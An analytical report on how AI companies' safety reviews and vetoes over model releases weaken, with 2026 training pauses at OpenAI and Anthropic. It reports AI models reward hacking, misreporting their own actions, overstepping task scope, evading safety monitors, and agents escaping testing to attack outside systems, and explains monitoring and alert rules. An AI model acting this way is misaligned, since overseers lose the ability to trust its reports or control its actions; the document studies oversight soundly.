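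A version number can have the same effect as a legal exemption. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report (Daily AI Bites, *OpenAI Just Released GPT-4.1 Without a Safety Report*). A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would be no separate report because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Someone may still have reviewed the model, and OpenAI may well have been right about its capabilities, but outsiders had to trust OpenAI's classification.

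OpenAI's framework covers even a small update if it produces an unexpectedly large gain in capability. This rule works only if staff test updates that they expect to be harmless.

Several small updates can also add up to a large one. Suppose a company releases five updates to Heron, and each raises its effective compute by 40 per cent. (Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods.) Together, the updates multiply effective compute by 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. If safety compares each version only with the previous one, it may never see a reason for a full review. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy avoided this by comparing a new model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. It required another assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

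Previews are another problem, because a company can describe a model as unfinished while many people are already using it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without the safety documentation that normally accompanies its major models. Within days, it opened the model to users of its free app. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told Maxwell Zeff for TechCrunch's *Google Is Shipping Gemini Models Faster Than Its AI Safety Reports* (2025) that Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Google published a first version of the documentation in mid-April.

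Google's explanation would be easier to accept for a trial with forty chosen customers. Once anyone can use a model for free, general availability changes little about who could misuse it, though it may bring higher usage limits and a service guarantee. A safety team whose veto applied only at general availability could delay those changes, but the public would already have the model.

Even a small preview makes a later refusal harder. If Heron's forty business customers have spent May building products around it, an objection from the safety team in June would break those products as well as delay the launch. The product team can then argue, correctly, that withdrawal would hurt people who have done nothing wrong. It can also point to a month without serious trouble, although the behavior of forty businesses under contract is a poor guide to what the worst public users will try.

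### Models already in use inside the company

A company can use a model internally for months without calling it a release. When Heron's training ends in March, an engineer might connect it to the code repository to see whether it is useful, and other teams might then ask for access. By April it could be writing some of the software that the company will use to train its next model, and nobody would be able to say when internal deployment began. A veto that covers only public release would never have applied.

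If the safety team refuses to approve Heron in June, customers can't use it, but it keeps running on the company's own systems. Some risks are greater there. Heron may have access to source code, internal messages and the weights of other models, and it may have weaker safeguards than a public version would, because researchers find safeguards inconvenient. The safety team could ask for the right to stop internal use too, but by June half the engineering department may depend on Heron, and the safety team may be using it to run its own tests.

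Months of internal use can also count in favour of release, because staff know the model, like it and have not seen it do anything terrible. Their experience is useful evidence about accidents in ordinary work. It is much weaker evidence about misuse, because employees rarely try to build weapons with the model, and weaker still about whether the model behaves well only because it detects that it is being monitored.

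OpenAI's 2025 framework partly closes this gap. It covers agents (systems that can carry out a series of actions on their own) that the company uses only internally, if they are significant and substantially advance the frontier of capability. Someone must still judge whether an agent meets those conditions, and the engineers who want to use it probably have the best information. The safety review between stages that the company described in its November 2026 account goes further because it applies before any internal use.

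California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. This requirement gives officials some idea of what is happening inside the companies, but it gives nobody the power to block internal use, and a model could enter use and spread through a company between two summaries.

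A model can also do harm before it is in regular internal use. The OpenAI agents that got into another company's systems in July 2026 were still under evaluation, so a veto holder waiting for a release proposal would have had nothing to refuse.

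## How the safety function loses staff, standing and firm thresholds

A safety team can receive every model on time and still lose most of its power to stop one. The company may understaff the team or rewrite the threshold that would have justified a refusal. Product and engineering rarely lose power this way, because a launch can't happen without them.

Suppose staff cuts raise safety's chance of approving an unsafe model from 0.2, the rate used earlier, to 0.5. If product and engineering look for danger as carefully as safety once did, the company releases 2 per cent of unsafe models instead of 0.8 per cent. If those two teams each refuse only one model in ten, for reasons of price or reliability, the share rises from 16.2 to 40.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.9²).

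### Fewer people for each release

Each release can get less review without any cuts to the safety team, even in years when its head can truthfully report record hiring. Suppose ten reviewers each work 48 weeks a year and share five releases, so each release gets 96 weeks of their time. If releases double every year while the team grows by a quarter, each release gets 60 weeks in the second year and 37.5 in the third.

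Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the OpenAI employees working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most valuable work, had left by August 2024. Meanwhile, the company grew from about 770 employees in late 2023 to 1,700 a year later, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Together these figures imply that the group's share of the workforce fell to roughly a quarter of its earlier level. But many of these people studied future systems rather than testing the next release, and OpenAI may have hired testers for other teams.

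### The computing power promised to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ten months later both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI closed the team and reassigned the remaining 25 or so members. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the work would move into broader research.

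OpenAI's safety team never got close to the 20 per cent of computing power it was promised, according to six people who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. The team could request extra chips between quarterly budgets, but senior managers routinely refused. The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

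Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. Another said it had troubled the team from the start. The sources also described Sutskever as the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for the team's allocation. If that is right, the allocation depended more on his influence than on the company's public promise.

The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody explained whether it meant 5 per cent a year or a small amount at first and most of it in the fourth year. Even a steady 5 per cent would have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's total computing power, because the company defined it by the computing power it had in July 2023. If capacity doubled every year, that amount would be about 0.6 per cent of the total by the fourth year.

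OpenAI did not comment to Kahn, but it told US senators in 2024 that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. Its original announcement gives this reading some support. OpenAI introduced the 20 per cent commitment alongside the new team, but also wrote that it expected many teams to contribute.

When Leike left, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each model, and they emphasised rigorous testing of models under development. That emphasis is a defensible research preference, and it could even have helped the people who review releases.

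OpenAI's Superalignment team had no veto over releases, so closing it did not remove one. But release reviewers also need computing power. If they have to ask the head of research for it, a refusal can weaken their review without being seen as an override.

### Safety under the head of research

OpenAI has closed other teams since then, but critics who count these closures include some teams that had little to do with releases and could not have stopped a model. AGI Readiness, which OpenAI dissolved in October 2024, advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more capable systems. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned at the same time and wrote that neither was ready, a view he thought OpenAI's leaders would mostly share. Mission Alignment, which OpenAI closed in February 2026, promoted the company's mission. A spokesperson called it "a support function", as quoted in The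 Indian Express' *After superalignment and AGI Readiness, OpenAI shutters the mission alignment team*.

The changes of July 2026 came much closer to release decisions. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for two years and whose work included the tests for dangerous capabilities, left as OpenAI merged safety and research under one executive. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). In his memo, Chen described faster training, shorter release cycles and safety work that was becoming harder to coordinate (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*).

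A good argument for this arrangement is that people who work beside researchers could notice a problem months earlier than a separate safety team would. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* points out that a separate team may see a model only after researchers have made most of the important choices.

Safety staff could also find it harder to refuse. If safety and research disagree about Heron, Glaese can settle the matter before it reaches the Safety Advisory Group or the chief executive. She may settle it well, but she is also responsible for research progress, and nobody above her would necessarily learn of the disagreement. A company could get much of the benefit of early involvement by seating safety staff with the researchers but having someone outside research manage them and decide their promotions.

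OpenAI has also merged at least one non-safety team into other groups. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* reports that the company moved its robotics staff into research and product organisations. The mergers may therefore reflect a general dislike of separate teams rather than hostility to safety. The effects differ, though, because a safety team, unlike a robotics team, needs to be independent of the people whose work it reviews.

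### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) also covered the change.

OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said the company still had the team, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted that the two sides agreed that senior staff within existing teams each handled one kind of risk. She also wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

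The dispute is therefore mainly about whether several specialists with a common boss are still a team. Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture. Jain could presumably have it, but only if she has time to combine the specialists' findings. Combining them matters when a model falls just below the thresholds for both cyber and self-improvement, because one weakness in its safeguards could make the two abilities more dangerous together than either specialist would expect.

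The team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, also moved. He had joined from Anthropic in February 2026 and went on to study AI systems that improve themselves, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. He and Heidecke, the two people best placed to remember what OpenAI had promised at earlier launches, had left their posts within weeks. A successor can read the files but may not know which objections the company once took seriously.

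ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) also lists commercial leaders among OpenAI's recent departures, including the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer, so the turnover is weak evidence that the company was singling out safety staff. But the product team can replace an executive without losing its power over a launch, whereas a new head of safety has yet to show that she can refuse to approve a model and keep her job.

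### The cost of objecting

Companies often reward product managers for shipping. If safety reviewers share in a bonus for launching on time, they lose money when they refuse to sign off.

Leaving in protest has also put employees' equity at risk. Until 2024, OpenAI's separation agreements let it take back vested equity from former employees who criticised it. Employees who refused to sign would also lose their equity, Kahn reported. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. The clause could still have kept people quiet, because they couldn't know that OpenAI would not enforce it.

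In September 2026, OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of giving an outside safety researcher information about its models' internal designs, and dismissed them a week later, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Some of their messages had been set to disappear.

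OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak said managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator investigating the July attack by OpenAI's agents, although talking to METR was his job. The three said they had never received a written explanation. In an open letter, they said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

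Outsiders can't tell who is right without the messages. A developer has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and Anthropic also excludes model architectures from what its employees should share with METR. But the researchers had been raising concerns internally about new architectures that might be harder to understand or control. Colleagues with similar concerns would need to know which rule the three had broken, and OpenAI has not said publicly. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify shutting out independent evaluators. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI said it would soon announce collaborations with several outside organisations, and that researchers from METR and Redwood Research had assessed its safety systems in a pilot. This is some evidence against that fear, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

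When David Robinson left OpenAI, he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He had written the safety reports behind 12 launches in three and a half years there, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson's essay is one person's judgement, but few people had seen as many launches from the safety side.

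### Review changes at Meta and Twitter

Meta's changes concerned privacy and the social effects of its apps rather than catastrophic risk. In May 2025 NPR, citing internal documents, reported that the company planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Human reviewers previously had to approve many product changes before launch. Under the new process, a product team would usually fill in a questionnaire and receive an immediate decision with a list of requirements. The team would then confirm that it had met them.

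Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human experts for new or complex problems. NPR's documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automated checks had replaced much of the manual work. Automation could have strengthened review if the company had kept the same number of reviewers, because with a tenth of the cases they could have spent ten times as long on each. The outcome of a review now depends heavily on the questionnaire, because a product team that misunderstands a risk may answer in a way that keeps the change from reaching a human reviewer.

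Twitter's review weakened much faster. In May 2022 the company settled with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), agreeing to pay $150 million and to review the privacy and security of new products before launch. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and dismissed about half the staff. In November the heads of privacy, information security and compliance resigned within a day of Twitter launching a new paid subscription, Twitter Blue. Former employees later testified that the launch was too fast for the company to follow its normal security and privacy review, according to a court filing the US government made on the FTC's behalf.

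The company, by then called X, asked the court to end or change the settlement and to block Musk's deposition. It argued that the FTC's investigation was biased and out of control. A judge refused in November 2023.

Twitter's duty to conduct reviews came from a legal order that Musk could not repeal, but the order did not secure a proper review of that launch. It did allow the government to question former staff under oath. Long-serving employees also kept some authority. According to a later FTC letter, Musk ordered staff in December 2022 to give an outside writer full access to the company's systems, and security employees intervened to protect users' private information.

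### Telling erosion from a justified revision

A safety team with enough staff can still lose its grounds for refusing a release if the company changes its thresholds. Some changes are improvements, since a test may measure the wrong thing or a new safeguard may make an old danger manageable. To tell a justified revision from erosion, it helps to ask whether the company made the change before or after a model approached the threshold, who approved it, and whether new evidence supported it.

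Companies often discover that a threshold is badly drawn only when a model gets near it, so changing it late does not prove bad faith. But a late change should require stronger evidence than an earlier one, and approval from someone who does not gain from the release. The evidence should also be about the model's danger, because a competitor's launch may change how much business a company loses by being cautious, but it doesn't make the company's own model safer.

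OpenAI and Anthropic have both made changes that critics regard as erosion.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release only if the risk remaining after safeguards is "medium" or lower; no exception for what rivals do | Release of a High model with sufficient safeguards; requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and a pause if these are missing | No pause if the company lacks a significant lead over competitors |

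### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the April revision as focusing more sharply on the most important risks and setting stronger requirements for minimising them. Parts of the revision were stricter. OpenAI added Safeguards Reports to its existing Capabilities Reports and planned to publish both with each launch, according to The Decoder.

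The clause about rivals attracted more attention. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI would have to "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed" and meet the conditions on overall risk, disclosure and relative protection described earlier. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) connects the policy change to competitive pressure to release models quickly. The week before, 12 former employees had argued in a court brief that OpenAI's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners.

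The reasoning behind the clause is plausible if people who want to misuse a model can choose freely among developers. They would pick the least protected model, so OpenAI's strict safeguards would prevent little harm. But the rival's model might be unavailable in some countries, or the rival might fix it a month later. None of the four conditions requires OpenAI to restore its safeguards if that happens.

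OpenAI added the clause before it had treated any model as High in biology, which counts in its favour. But it was not very early, because in February 2025 the company had already written that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats, and it first treated a product as High that July. The approval process is weaker, because under the framework the chief executive has the final say over revisions and also decides on releases. OpenAI also did not point to a rival's release that made the clause necessary. It gave itself permission to act later, so the harder test will come if it uses the clause for a particular model. Until then, the clause mainly gives a product team one more argument against a refusal.

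The same revision stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk. Fortune described this as a move from mandatory testing to voluntary consideration, and noted that studies had found chatbots highly persuasive. In research at Cornell and MIT, for instance, conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. The timing is not very suspicious, because GPT-4o's borderline "medium" persuasion rating the year before was a full level below the one that would block a release. The evidence did not suggest that the capability had become less important, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that persuasion rarely causes harm on the scale the framework covers.

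OpenAI also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels. Neither had ever stopped a release, but a move from low to medium showed outsiders that a model was getting closer to a level that could. Without these levels, it is harder to tell whether OpenAI changed a threshold well before its models got close to it or only afterward.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original promise was stronger, although version 2 of its policy already allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who had been in charge of the policy, told Time magazine that Anthropic made the 2026 change because stopping its model training would not help anyone, and unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

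In the earlier example of five companies whose reviewers often share a report, the chance that at least one releases its dangerous model was about 42 per cent. If one company paused and the other four carried on, that chance would fall to about 36 per cent. The company that paused might lose its position for a modest but real reduction in risk, and all five companies could use that argument to keep going.

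Chris Painter of METR told Time he understood the change but worried that moving away from clear thresholds could let danger grow gradually, without any single moment that sets off an alarm. Investigators of industrial accidents call a similar drift the normalisation of deviance.

Anthropic made the change as its models were approaching one of the thresholds. That month, it was already finding it harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Its approval rules are better than OpenAI's, because version 2 of its policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

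The evidence is mixed. Anthropic had learned that its assessments were more subjective than it had hoped. That is a good reason to rewrite the tests or ask outsiders to judge unclear results, but not to stop promising a pause, since uncertainty about a dangerous capability normally calls for more caution. Most of the case for dropping the pledge was about competition, which Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023. It may have hoped then that other companies or governments would adopt similar limits, and it was fair to reconsider when they did not. Their inaction suggests that the pledge had become a greater competitive disadvantage, but it is not evidence that the models had become safer.

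The change was therefore made openly and through a better process than OpenAI's, but it still looks more like erosion than the correction of a bad threshold. A pledge to pause matters most when competitors are close behind. Under the new condition, two equally advanced developers could each decide that they had no significant lead, and neither would have to pause.

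## Releases and training runs held back in 2026

Within months of Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused parts of their work, and OpenAI had cancelled a scheduled release. These cases show that a large developer can stop when its leaders want to. It is much harder to find a case in which work stopped when safety staff wanted it to and leaders did not.

### Anthropic's holds in the spring

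In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic took these as signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. It went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training tasks.

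In April, Anthropic began a longer hold, freezing all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month. These environments are the tasks and scoring rules a model trains on, and staff were producing them faster than they could check them. Some runs had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach it to hide its thinking. Anthropic found problems in more than 10 per cent of the production environments, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before staff could use it again.

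Also in April, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. For a few months, security staff seem to have had real authority over product and research. Anthropic does not name the executive who gave them that authority, or say who judged whether a team had met the criteria.

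That month Anthropic also withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported. Anthropic gave the companies testing the model up to $100 million in usage credits. A safer version came out in June.

All of this happened before the public incidents of July, so embarrassment over them cannot explain it. But most of the details come from Anthropic, which published its account of the training holds after the incidents.

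### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

The White House asked OpenAI in June to delay the broad rollout of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released the model in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Altman described the request to his staff, according to Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*.

OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but a company in its position might well treat such a request as an order. The government had just forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos returned on a limited basis only after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress".

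This hold shows that an outside body can slow a release without winning an argument inside the company, but not whether OpenAI's safety staff could have delayed the model themselves. The outside body faces political pressures of its own, however. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, warned that such restrictions could undercut the administration's AI strategy.

### Astra, from the August pauses to the September launch

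In response to its agents' July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

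The second trigger was a capability test. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Astra was not involved in the July attack.

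OpenAI applied its framework's rules for Critical models to Astra before it was sure that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. This is the best evidence of the year that a written threshold can stop a release or training run. But OpenAI wrote only that "we" had reached the conclusion, so the public does not know who argued for it or whether anyone argued against it.

OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra as Critical but judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, the kind of condition a safety team with a veto might attach to its approval.

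The evidence on the safeguards was mixed. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI considered this and launched the model anyway, partly because it had respected restrictions better than Sol in tests. That may have been the right decision, but the same company built the safeguards, tested them and decided they were good enough.

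OpenAI said the security work had come at "great cost" and delayed its research, but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Where it applies, the new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used to run models.

OpenAI told reporters that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The Astra finding supports that claim because it came from testing, but the first pause began immediately after the attack.

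### The 30-minute alert rule

The August announcement also included a rule for stopping work already under way. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a detection.

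If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams directly. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers every use with tools.

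Like a three-way veto, this rule favours stopping when nobody is sure, so a team that is asleep or undecided does not keep the run going. Unlike in a veto over releases, security takes part and product does not. Nobody involved has to defend a launch date, although researchers have their own deadlines.

OpenAI did not explain how the three teams reach their conclusion. With the error rates used earlier, they would let a real violation continue 0.8 per cent of the time if all three must agree that an alert is false, and 48.8 per cent of the time if any one team can dismiss it. The first figure is optimistic, because all three would probably be reading the same logs. Requiring agreement would also pause the work after 27 per cent of false alarms, but a needless pause may delay a training run by only a few hours. Unanimity is therefore much easier to justify here than for a release.

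During its own overhaul, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings as false positives, leaving flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. OpenAI's use of the word "conclusively" sets a higher bar for dismissing an alert, but tired people with half an hour to decide may still find the innocent explanation conclusive. Anthropic's new classifier for evaluations relies less on human judgement, since it blocks the action and ends the task before alerting anyone.

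The rule has other gaps. Work pauses only if there is an alert, and OpenAI did not say who may restart it or whether an executive can overrule a pause. OpenAI has since added a system called Control Room, which can quickly stop computing jobs when it detects a threat, according to Inc. Russia. Despite these gaps, the rule gives OpenAI's safety staff more power over a training run than over a launch, because they can help stop the run without first persuading Altman.

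### Anthropic's summer pauses and other delays

On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, it disclosed that it had already paused some of its work.

In response to incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing, Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some remained paused when it published its account. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic meant that it had not needed to stop training a whole model, but anyone who heard only the first would have thought that nothing had stopped.

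Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to strengthen security. A spokesperson told Axios about the delay in November, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. Who ordered the delay, how long it lasted and what it cost are not public. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

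A model can go unreleased without anyone having held it back. In August, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release, though staff used it heavily for coding and other work. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models of this kind (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026), so counting Model 2 as a safety hold would give Anthropic too much credit.

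### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

A month after OpenAI announced its new safeguards, one of its internal systems used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). A retrospective review found other, previously unnoticed cases of unauthorised internet access, according to a New York Times report carried by DT Next. Some of these cases may predate the alert rule, but they show that the rule depends heavily on detection.

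OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026), which left the company free to decide when it had met that condition.

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said a model that persists when a task gets difficult is also more likely to overstep, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

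InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra described its own actions inaccurately more often than the previous version did. It could start a task without asking the user's permission, and it tried to reach outside tools and services when that might have been unsafe.

After the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public evidence that it kept the promise. It is also the hold that most resembles a veto, because OpenAI's researchers raised concerns, according to the Associated Press, and a scheduled release did not go ahead.

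Nobody has said publicly who made the decision, or whether the researchers could have insisted if Altman had disagreed. OpenAI also had fairly little to gain from overriding an objection. It had launched GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, had just added two more GPT-6 models, and planned to release others soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. InfoCity reports that OpenAI planned to reuse the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training. Keeping a promise under those conditions is weak evidence about what would happen with a flagship model.

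### Who decided

For the company holds in this table, OpenAI and Anthropic have been more open about their reasons than about who decided. Neither has publicly named the person who made the final decision for any of them.

| Hold | Trigger | Length | Disclosed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview training rolled back, February | Reward hacking | Return to an earlier copy | Three days of training |
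| Anthropic: changes to training environments frozen, April | Flawed environments and accidental training on reasoning | About a month | No figure |
| OpenAI: training of models intended for release, summer | July attack and concern about Astra | Two weeks | "Great cost", no figure |
| OpenAI: largest planned training run, August | Need for stronger safeguards and evidence of alignment | Until 28 August | Research delays, no figure |
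| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments, summer | Unauthorised access during testing | Several weeks, longer for some | No figure |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models, September | Unauthorised internet access | 20 September to 1 October | No figure |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results on honesty and staying within scope | Never released | The October launch |

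OpenAI's written rules give the final decision on a release to the chief executive or a designate, and Altman publicly defended the August pause by saying his company was keeping its word. An executive therefore probably chose to impose most of OpenAI's holds. But employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. Brockman or Stuckey may have ordered some of the pauses.

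An executive can choose to pause partly because other people could hurt the company if it didn't. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. The threat of resignation can give staff some authority even if they have no formal right to stop a model, but only while the company needs them and believes they would leave.

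Investors may have mattered too. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how both companies, while preparing to list their shares, had to persuade Wall Street that they were growing quickly and assure governments that their models were safe. A short, well-publicised pause could help reassure governments without doing much damage to the companies' case to investors.

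### Warnings that led to no pause

Months before the July attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and they added no security protocols. The Times saw some of the messages, though the employees spoke anonymously and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

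OpenAI's August announcement partly supports the employees. The company wrote that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered all training runs that used tools. It then required monitoring for such runs with its more capable models. The employees appear to have asked for something similar months earlier, when a pause would have been much less disruptive, but they had no way to insist on it. A safety team with a veto over testing could have delayed the tests until the monitoring was ready.

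California made a broader version of this accusation in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The state adds that OpenAI provided the figure of more than 80 losses of control but refused to give full details.

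These allegations are untested, and the state makes them "based on information and belief". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* also reported OpenAI's earlier statements. The company had called the July attack a "warning shot" and said it was strengthening its controls and spending more on safeguards in response. Those statements do not address the claim about OpenAI's conduct before the attack.

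California's complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Which of the two happened is especially important for judging how OpenAI makes decisions. Better monitoring might have been enough if staff missed the signs, but if executives saw them and carried on, more monitoring would not have helped, and the safety team would have needed the power to stop the tests. The state is also asking for an injunction, which could, depending on its terms, restrict testing in a way that OpenAI's chief executive could not waive.

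### Staff fears about unreleased models

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. It had spoken to more than 24 people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

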